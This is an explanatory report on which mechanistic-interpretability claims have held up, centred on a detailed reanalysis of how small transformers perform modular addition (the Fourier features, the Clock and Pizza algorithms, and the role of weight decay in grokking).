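# Interpretability findings that held up, and what separates them from claims that shrank

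## What does it mean for an interpretability claim to hold up?

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. Engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns, and a network can perform very well without anyone knowing how. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, one part of the field, as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers have published many such explanations, especially since 2020. Some still hold as first written, while others turned out to be true of fewer networks, or of a smaller part of a network's behaviour, than the researchers had thought.

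### The parts of a network

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Training starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed, and adjusts them step by step. The weights stay fixed after training, while the neuron's output, called its activation, changes with the input.

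Most language models today are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the network. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head computes how much attention to pay to each earlier token and copies a mix of their information in those proportions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers are blocks of ordinary neurons that process each position separately. Heads and MLP layers all add their outputs to one running total per position, and the network uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that this addition makes transformers comparatively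 easy to analyze, because a researcher can examine how much any single component contributed to the total.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, either in one neuron or in a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Researchers study directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out much of this vocabulary, describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation.

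Researchers differ on what counts as a "feature". Barez and colleagues require that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the word for any subspace of the activations and leave it to experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything. Two papers that report a "feature" may therefore have shown quite different things.

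### Watching, reading and intervening

The easiest evidence to collect comes from feeding a network many inputs and recording which ones activate a given neuron most. This shows that the neuron's activity correlates with some property in that particular set of inputs, and it can mislead badly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. Among questions from Quora, those that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and opened with a date, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

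The team then ran a baseline. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Nobody had reason to think the random directions were meaningful, so a clean pattern in one dataset is weak evidence of what a neuron represents, at least in a model like BERT. A related method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may never use it.

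Weights are the same for every input, so what a researcher reads from them does not depend on a choice of dataset. Olah and colleagues note that for a small enough circuit, statements about its behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning. But a large weight may do nothing useful. Weights show what a network could do, and it takes data to find out which of those things it does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model has to fit the links among some 4,000 tokens through a channel of 256 numbers, and some links become large as a by-product. Other paths usually outweigh this one, and whenever it does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse. Such connections are common. Deleting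 the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 0.01 nats.

Claims about causes need an experiment that changes something inside the network. Ablation removes a component, typically by overwriting its activations with zeros or with their average. Activation patching overwrites them with values from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one layer's output with the saved values. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that layer carried information about which landmark the sentence names. This test is more specific than ablation because it leaves out whatever the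 two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the answer is a place.

To test whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, researchers copy its activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not. To test whether it is necessary, they copy in the other direction. The two tests can give different results. If component C responds only when A and B are both active, restoring A alone does nothing, but disrupting A breaks the behaviour. If C responds when either is active, restoring A works, but disrupting A alone has no effect. Real networks contain both arrangements. For example, some attention heads stay inactive until an experimenter ablates another head, then replace part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablated head seemed less than a third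 as important as it was. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model with enough redundancy, patching any one of several components flips the output but ablating any one of them does not.

Patching also provides no evidence about prompts the experimenter didn't try, and researchers disagree about what some interventions reveal even on the prompts tested. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching along a chosen direction, rather than a whole component, can create an "illusion", in which the intervention activates a pathway that plays no part in the normal run. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) answers that these effects are facts about how networks work, and that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations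 everyone would want to keep. Both sides accept that the effects occur, but they disagree about whether an effect produced by an intervention reveals something about the undisturbed network, and many mechanism claims depend on the answer.

### Four kinds of claim

Imagine a paper about a small language model that is good at closing quotations. (The paper, the model and all its numbers are invented.) Its authors find an attention head that, inside a quotation, attends to the opening quotation mark. This is an existence claim, that a network contains a component of a stated kind. They also propose that the head copies information about whether the mark was single or double, and that a later MLP layer uses this to raise the logit of the matching closing mark. This is a mechanism claim, about the steps by which the network computes its output. The title refers to how "language models" close quotations,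 which is a generality claim because it extends the finding to other networks, tasks, seeds or sizes. The abstract attributes most of the model's success to the head, which is a share claim, about how much of a behaviour the mechanism accounts for.

A second team then tests these claims. The head still attends to the opening mark in novels, news reports and legal documents, so the existence claim holds. But when the team patches the head's output from a passage with single marks into a passage with double marks, the model still closes with a double mark. The head apparently signals only that a quotation is open, and the model tracks the type of mark some other way, so about half of the proposed mechanism holds. Nine out of ten copies of the model, trained from different seeds, contain a similar head, but the team finds none in a larger model of another design. Ablating the head lowers the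 rate of correct closings from 96% to 81%, which is far too small a drop to support "most", though the team should check for backup heads before publishing that conclusion.

Some of a paper's claims can hold up while others fail. Olah and colleagues give the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two are still textbook biology, but the third, that cells form in a way similar to crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues offered their own essay in the same spirit, with separate claims about features, circuits and "universality", the idea that the same features and circuits form across models. They wrote that they had only anecdotal evidence for universality.

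Claims about how widely a finding applies, or how much of a behaviour it explains, are especially easy to overstate. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that "the same circuit" can mean several things. For example, heads in two models may do the same job but sit in different layers. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which leaves a substantial share to other components. Joshi and colleagues compared the verbs in 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods used. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, for instance when a patching result was called "the circuit" for a behaviour although the experiment had only found a circuit. They attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology rather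 than to unreliable findings. Some claims that later "shrank" were therefore narrower from the start than they sounded.

### Surviving a test

In this report, a published claim is durable if it has survived, as stated, later tests that could have refuted it. It has contracted if only a narrower version survived, and it is overturned if no useful version did. A claim that nobody has seriously tested is none of these, however often people cite it.

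Probably many claims remain unrefuted only because nobody has tested them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. If nobody has checked a second model, the lack of a refutation reflects researchers' habits and is very weak evidence about networks. Passing a test is stronger evidence because the claim could have failed. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue to match. The prediction would have failed publicly if the orchid had a different pollinator, but the moth was found more than four decades later.

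A test only counts if the claim rules out some possible results. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for interpretability claims that targeted tests or interventions could disprove. They repeat an older complaint that attention heatmaps and similar visualizations often build intuition without making a claim that could be proved false. Claims about circuits can meet this standard, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change, and that prediction can be wrong.

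A claim can also avoid failing if researchers adjust the test or the claim afterwards. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives no evidential weight to a success reached by trying one measure after another and dropping each as soon as it fails. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting a numerical threshold before the analysis, so that a claim that misses it has clearly failed and cannot be quietly replaced by a weaker version. Judging in hindsight whether a claim held up carries the same risk, because almost every claim that shrank has a core that is still true, and anyone who quotes only that core can call the whole claim a success. This is why a claim must survive in the form in which it is stated.

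### Three results and three explanations

Three findings have the best reputation for durability:

- Small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime, so that the count wraps round like the hours on a clock, represent the numbers with Fourier features, which are sines and cosines at a few frequencies.
- Image-recognition networks contain curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges in a particular orientation.
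- Transformer language models contain induction heads, attention heads that, after "A B ... A", attend to the earlier B and raise its probability as the next token.

Worded this way, all three are existence claims with some generality. The mechanism and share claims made alongside them need to be judged separately. The three findings are well regarded. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can carry out interpretability research, includes the induction circuit and a Fourier-feature circuit among ten well-established results for the agents to replicate.

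People have offered three explanations of why these findings lasted. The first is that the researchers reverse engineered the whole computation, down to the weights, which left little room for later surprises. The second is that the settings were simple, with small networks or clean tasks. The third is that other teams independently found the same thing in other networks.

All of these are plausible, but the three cases were picked after everyone knew how they had turned out, so a property they share may not be why they held up. For example, curve detectors, induction heads and Fourier features all have memorable names, which nobody thinks is the reason. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the problem with four students who go to the nurse's office after eating different lunches that all included coleslaw. The nurse might suspect the coleslaw, but she has seen only the sick students,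 and if the healthy ones all ate it too, the inference fails. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

Including claims that shrank supplies some of the cases we would miss by studying only findings that held up. But people check famous claims more often than obscure ones, so both groups leave out findings that nobody retested.

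The other difficulty is that there are so few cases. If half of all interpretability findings had some irrelevant property, three findings would all share it by luck one time in eight. With three independent properties of this kind, the chance that all three findings share at least one is 1 − (7/8)³, or about one in three. Choosing the cases at random would not fix this, because a small random sample can easily be unrepresentative, as William & Mary's *Case Selection Module* warns.

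A handful of cases is too few to measure how much a property helps a claim hold up, but a single counterexample can refute a strict rule. Full reverse engineering doesn't guarantee that a claim will hold up if even one fully reverse-engineered claim later shrank, and it isn't required if even one claim held up without it.

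## How do small networks add numbers modulo a prime, and what showed it?

Adding two numbers modulo 113 means dividing their sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which leaves 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, so a researcher can test a network on every possible input. The mathematics of the task is also well understood.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task and worked out from its weights and activations how it got its answers. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and represents each token by 128 numbers. Its input is three tokens, "a b =", and at the equals sign it produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer c. Every number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5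 comes between 4 and 6.

The team trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each of which was one pass through all the training pairs followed by one update of the weights. The team also used strong weight decay (set to 1), which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update.

The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the test pairs, so it had memorized the answers. Then, around epoch 10,000, its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues had already reported this kind of delayed jump in *Grokking* (2022), which gave it its name. In their most extreme example, a network learning division modulo 97 reached near-perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to do as well on unseen cases. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained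 on modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle, but they didn't work out what the network did with it.

### Adding angles

If we place the numbers 0 to 112 at equal steps around a circle, we can add two numbers modulo 113 by adding their angles, because a full turn leads back to the same point. The steps can also be larger. At frequency k, each number sits k steps further round than the one before, so the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Any whole-number frequency works, because 113 of these larger steps make exactly k full turns. Frequencies k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, which leaves 56 different ones.

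Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network does the following:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), at a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
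3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The output weights also add up these cosines over all the frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

The cosine of the angle w(a+b−c) reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, because that is when the angle is a whole number of turns.

The first step is easy for a transformer because the embedding is a lookup table that can hold any numbers. The third is also easy because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c and can be stored in the weights. The second step is harder because it multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, and most of a transformer only adds. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can vary with the input. Neurons can also approximate a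 product because their outputs are nonlinear functions of their inputs.

At frequency 14, for example, the number 50 sits 22/113 of the way round the circle, because 14 × 50 = 700, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113. The cosine there is 0.341 and the sine is 0.940. By the same calculation, 80 sits at 103/113, with a cosine of 0.849 and a sine of −0.528. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786. That is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn, which is where frequency 14 puts 17, the remainder when 50 + 80 is divided by 113.

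### Why one frequency isn't enough

A single frequency would be enough in principle, because its cosine reaches 1 only at the right answer, but some wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 1, an answer that is off by one gets cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, only about 0.0015 less than the right answer. A higher frequency has the same problem with different wrong answers. At frequency 14, the wrong answers with the highest cosine are off by 8, since 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. The network would have to multiply such logits by several thousand to give the right answer a high probability, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

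The network that the team studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each gives the right answer a cosine of 1, for a total of 5. Wrong answers get the following:

| Frequency | Off by 1 | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
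| Total | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |
| Gap to the right answer | 6.97 | 3.60 | 2.41 |

At frequencies 14 and 42, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost the same as the right one, but at frequency 35 it gets almost the lowest score possible. With all five frequencies combined, the closest rivals are off by 16 and trail the right answer by 2.41, over 1,500 times the margin from a single frequency. (Nanda and colleagues give −0.56 for frequency 52 at a distance of 16. The correct value is −0.65, which slightly helps their argument.) The table weights all frequencies equally, but the trained network gives 42 and 52 about 1.5 times the weight of the other three, so the real gaps are somewhat different.

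### Checking the algorithm against the network

An algorithm that would work is not necessarily the one the network uses. Nanda and colleagues offered four lines of evidence that it was.

The team first looked for periodic patterns. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, like splitting a chord into its notes. When the team applied it to the embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had an appreciable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those. Attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as a and b changed. The transform splits the logits into 12,769 components, and only 20 of them were large.

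Finding so few frequencies by chance would be very surprising, so this is good evidence that the network represents numbers with Fourier features. It is much weaker evidence about the algorithm, since a network could use sines and cosines in several ways, and the team itself called it "suggestive". *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later described a second algorithm that starts from the same circles but combines the two numbers differently.

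The team then examined the weights that connect the MLP neurons to the logits, a grid of 113 × 512 numbers. The grid could draw on as many as 113 independent combinations of neurons, but it draws mainly on about ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, as the third step of the algorithm requires. The remainder accounts for less than 0.55% of the grid's overall magnitude.

If the second step is right too, the two products in each trigonometric identity should appear in equal amounts in the neurons' activations along those ten directions, with a minus sign between them for the cosine and a plus sign for the sine. For the cosine at frequency 14, the team measured 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), and for the sine both amounts were 44.1. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. This tests the algorithm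 because a network that merely contained waves in a and in b would not be expected to combine them in these proportions. The final logits also fit, with five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explaining 95% of their variance.

Individual neurons and attention heads provide a third line of evidence. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The neurons therefore fall into groups by frequency, and the network runs five small calculations in parallel, one for each frequency. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group, for instance, affect the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine at that frequency. Two of the attention heads multiply sines and cosines of a single frequency, as the identities require, and the other two seem to amplify the embedding.

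However, a formula that matches a neuron's output doesn't explain how the neuron produces it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this analysis describes the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other.

Finally, the team changed the network to test whether the parts they had identified mattered. Loss here is the average negative log probability the network gives the right answer. A perfect network would score 0, and one that guessed uniformly would score ln 113, or 4.73.

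| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms in the neurons | 0.000000055 |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 0.000000072 |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

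Removing everything but the key frequencies cuts the loss by 70%, but this matters little in practice because the network was already almost perfect. Nanda and colleagues likewise treated an increase in loss as negligible because it started from so low a base, although the loss at least tripled when they ablated the path that carries information around the MLP layer. The last row is far more informative, because removing the ten directions multiplies the loss by about twenty million and makes the network do worse than if it guessed uniformly.

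Most of these ablations test the representation. They show that the network depends on the key frequencies and very little else, but a different algorithm could depend on the same frequencies. The ablation in the third row of the table tests the algorithm more directly, because it removes everything from the neurons except the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and the network still works. But it shows only that the neurons' output contains what the algorithm needs, and the neurons might compute that output in more than one way.

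The evidence for the sines and cosines at the start, the summed angle in the middle and the logits at the end is unusually thorough, and the ablations make it unlikely that a second mechanism works alongside this one. But for the multiplication inside the MLP layer, the team fitted formulas to the neurons' activations without deriving them from the weights, so the abstract's claim that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm is too strong for that step.

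### Other seeds and other networks

The team trained four more copies of the network from different seeds and found three or four key frequencies in each, but the frequencies differed between copies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it, as in the first network. The claim that the finding generalizes therefore applies to the kind of feature, not to particular frequencies.

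They also varied the amount of training data, the prime and the number of layers, and concluded that every network that learned the task with weight decay used some variation of the algorithm. Most of the networks fit this description well. In those trained with primes of 53 and 109, cosines at the key frequencies explained between 88% and 98.5% of the variance in the logits. But in a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64%, and the paper does not specify how poor a fit would count against the claim.

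The team trained some of the networks with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, instead of weight decay. These networks' embeddings were not concentrated in a few frequencies, and with the lightest dropout the cosines explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues speculated that these networks needed more training, or that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its information. Either may be true, but the results still suggest that the concentration in a few frequencies may partly be a product of weight decay.

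### What happens before the jump

Grokking looks like a sudden discovery. Since the team knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back through its training and check when it had started using them. They defined two measures for this:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything from the logits except the summed-angle terms at the key frequencies (and a constant). It measures how well the network would do if it relied on the algorithm alone.
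- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them, whereas a network that relies on the algorithm should suffer badly.

For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss. The network was getting better at the training pairs without the key frequencies, so it was memorizing. From then until about epoch 9,400, a phase the team calls circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. But excluded loss rose, which means the network's answers on the training pairs depended more and more on the key frequencies. Restricted loss also began to fall.

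Test loss dropped only in the third phase, which the team calls cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Restricted loss kept falling, the weights shrank sharply and the embedding became much more concentrated in a few frequencies. In the team's account, the network had already learned an algorithm that works on unseen pairs, but what it had memorized still interfered with its answers on those pairs. Weight decay then removed the memorized part because the algorithm could do the same job with smaller weights. The four other seeds went through the same three phases. All finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

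These measures are the best argument in the paper that understanding a mechanism is useful, since they show gradual progress that accuracy does not show. They depend on hindsight, because the team had to know the final frequencies before it could track them. One way around this, given in a footnote, is to compute excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and take the largest. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures can't be used to predict when the jump will come.

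### Does grokking need weight decay?

Weight decay is central to the cleanup explanation, and Nanda and colleagues argued that grokking requires it or some other form of regularization, which pushes training towards simpler solutions. When they set weight decay to zero, the network never grokked. Excluded loss didn't rise either, so the circuit apparently never formed. With moderate dropout in place of weight decay, all three seeds grokked at each of two dropout rates. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never led to grokking.

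Later experiments confirm that weight decay matters a great deal in set-ups like this one. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs of addition modulo 97 at each of eight weight decay settings. No run grokked at 0.001 or 0.01. Every run grokked between 0.1 and 1.0, and the time it took fell from about 12,700 steps to 2,100 as weight decay rose. Only three runs grokked at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) used simpler, linear models to derive a formula in which the delay before grokking shrinks as weight decay grows. Kim found that the delay in modular addition followed this formula.

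But a network can grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example, which they chose to show how late the jump can come. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, in networks whose weights kept growing throughout training. This fits poorly with the cleanup explanation, in which the weights should shrink. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which the delay can persist without weight decay.

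Nanda and colleagues knew that others had seen grokking without weight decay, and they speculated that spikes in the loss during those runs acted as a hidden form of regularization. That may be right for some runs, but no experiment could refute the claim that grokking requires regularization if every run that groks is assumed to have had some, visible or hidden. If regularization means something the experimenter adds, that claim has not held up well. The three phases still look sound as a description of networks trained with weight decay. The evidence about what the finished network computes is also unaffected, because it comes from the network's final weights and activations.

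### Why sines and cosines?

Nanda and colleagues showed that training had produced Fourier features, but didn't explain why. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for a simpler network with two layers and no attention. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out largest, with its input and output waves best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the rest until it dominates the neuron. This would explain why each neuron ends up with one frequency, and why a different random seed leads to different frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues also found that grokking begins with memorization, followed by two stages of generalization in which weight decay removes what is left over, much as Nanda and colleagues described in 2023.

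Their proofs cover an idealized version of training. In their experiments, with a prime of 23 and 512 neurons, the network used all 11 available frequencies instead of only a few. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), published eight months later, still treats the question as open. It points out that training doesn't have to find Fourier features just because a network can add with them, and that a theory that starts by splitting the weights into frequencies already assumes frequencies are the right thing to look for.

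## How much of the modular-addition result survived later study?

Nanda and colleagues mainly claimed that their trained network represents numbers as waves at a few frequencies, and that it adds two numbers by adding their angles. Later studies have mostly supported the claim about waves, though its wording needs some changes. Researchers have repeatedly revised the account of how the network combines the waves, and they still disagree about it.

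### Averaging two points

Zhong and colleagues named the angle-adding algorithm the Clock and asked whether every network that learns the task uses it. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives every token the same weight whatever the input, so the second network's attention heads could not multiply inputs together. That network still learned the task perfectly, and its embeddings also formed circles.

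The team proposed that this second network averages the two points instead of adding their angles, and named the algorithm the Pizza. Suppose the numbers 0 to 11 sit on a circle at steps of 30 degrees, with 0 at 0 degrees. The numbers 2 and 4 are at 60 and 120 degrees, so their midpoint is at 90 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 5 is also at 90 degrees, but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 11 is on the opposite side, at 270 degrees. All pairs that add up to 6 modulo 12 have their midpoints on this line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. To find the sum, the network can double the midpoint's angle. Both 90 and 270 degrees then become 180 degrees, which is where the number 6 sits.

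The distance from the centre to the midpoint is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, where w is 2π times the frequency divided by the modulus. This distance carries through to the logit for each possible answer c:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

A network can double an angle without multiplying one input by another, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a pair of ReLU neurons, which turn negative sums into zero, can compute an absolute value.

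The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close enough that a small error can change the direction of their midpoint. Networks overcome this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. When the team reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and was zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%.

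With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% isn't evidence for the Clock, because the two formulas differ by only one factor, and the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza network.

Zhong and colleagues also defined two metrics to classify networks automatically as Pizza or Clock. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The responses should match in a Pizza network, which uses only the sum of the two embeddings. The constant-attention network scored 99% and the ordinary one 33%. Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit depends on the difference between a and b. It is the spread of that logit among pairs with the same difference, divided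 by its spread among all pairs. Pizza networks typically score below 0.4 and Clock networks above it. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. The constant-attention network's high gradient symmetricity is weak evidence that it is a Pizza network, because its design passes on little except the sum of the embeddings, which almost guarantees a high score.

The team then mixed ordinary and constant attention according to an "attention rate", where 1 is fully ordinary and 0 is fully constant. (Yip and colleagues reverse this scale.) As the rate rose, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like scores, and wider networks needed a higher rate to switch. Some networks fell in between and may have used both algorithms.

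### How a layer of neurons doubles an angle

Zhong and his co-authors ran the MLP layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. This did not show how the layer does so, and Nanda and colleagues had likewise left open how their MLP layer multiplies. Yip and colleagues answered the question for networks with constant attention, again for addition modulo 59.

In the network they studied most closely, each of the 512 neurons responds mainly to one frequency. Each also has a phase φ, which determines where on the circle the neuron is most active. The weights from the neuron to the possible answers form a wave at the same frequency, with almost exactly twice the phase. Adding up the contributions of many neurons with different phases then approximates an integral:

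∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score the network must compute, apart from the distance factor, which multiplies the whole sum. An integral is the area under a curve, and a row of thin rectangles can approximate it. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines the rectangle's position, its weights determine the width, and the expression inside the integral gives the height.

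When the team tried every input, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the true area at each of the four key frequencies. The error bound they derived from the weights alone guaranteed only that the error was below 48% to 70%. They attributed the gap to not fully understanding how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

They then trained 150 more networks from other seeds. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output, except for neurons dominated by a constant term. Within those 100, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The integral therefore describes most constant-attention networks well, but a sizeable minority don't fit it well.

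He and colleagues found the same doubled phases in a simpler network without attention, and they describe the neurons as holding a majority vote. If a neuron squares its input, which makes the mathematics easier than ReLU does, its contribution to the score of c is proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets is useful. It is the same for every neuron, so it adds up across them. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and cancel when the phases are spread evenly around the circle.

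The team tested a trained ReLU network by replacing its activation function. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value or the square, but its accuracy fell to about 4% with x or x³, no better than guessing among 23 answers. The network evidently relies on the part of ReLU that treats x and −x alike, which fits well with the absolute values in the Pizza algorithm.

The problem with opposite numbers doesn't go away completely, even when the network uses every frequency equally. He et al. prove that the right answer to a + b then gets the highest score, but 2a and 2b get peaks half as high. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the network scores 11 highest, with smaller peaks at 6 and 16.

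### Are there really two algorithms?

Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted their network's final logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network had constant attention and its neurons were clearly doubling angles. They traced this to a second, weaker response in each neuron at twice its main frequency. Two numbers that are nearly opposite at the main frequency nearly coincide at the doubled one, so the second response raises the score of the right answer where the Pizza is weak. The 2023 Pizza paper had reported companion circles of this kind but concluded that they mattered little for the predictions. Isolating a single circle removes its companion, which probably explains why the Pizza formula fitted so much better in that experiment.

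A good fit between the Clock formula and the logits is therefore poor evidence that a network adds angles. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits of Nanda and colleagues' original network, slightly less than in this Pizza network. A Pizza network would also pass the ablation that left only the cosine and sine of the summed angle in the neurons, so passing it is poor evidence too. The Pizza's extra factor averages about 0.64 over all input pairs, so the right answer still has the highest logit after the variation in that factor is removed.

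Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the networks labelled Clock and Pizza do the same thing. For each frequency, they took all the MLP neurons that share it and plotted their joint input, before the ReLU, for every pair (a, b). If attention had already added the angles, only a + b would matter and the points would form a circle. If attention merely adds the two embeddings, the points should fill a disc, because the midpoints between embeddings lie at all distances from the centre.

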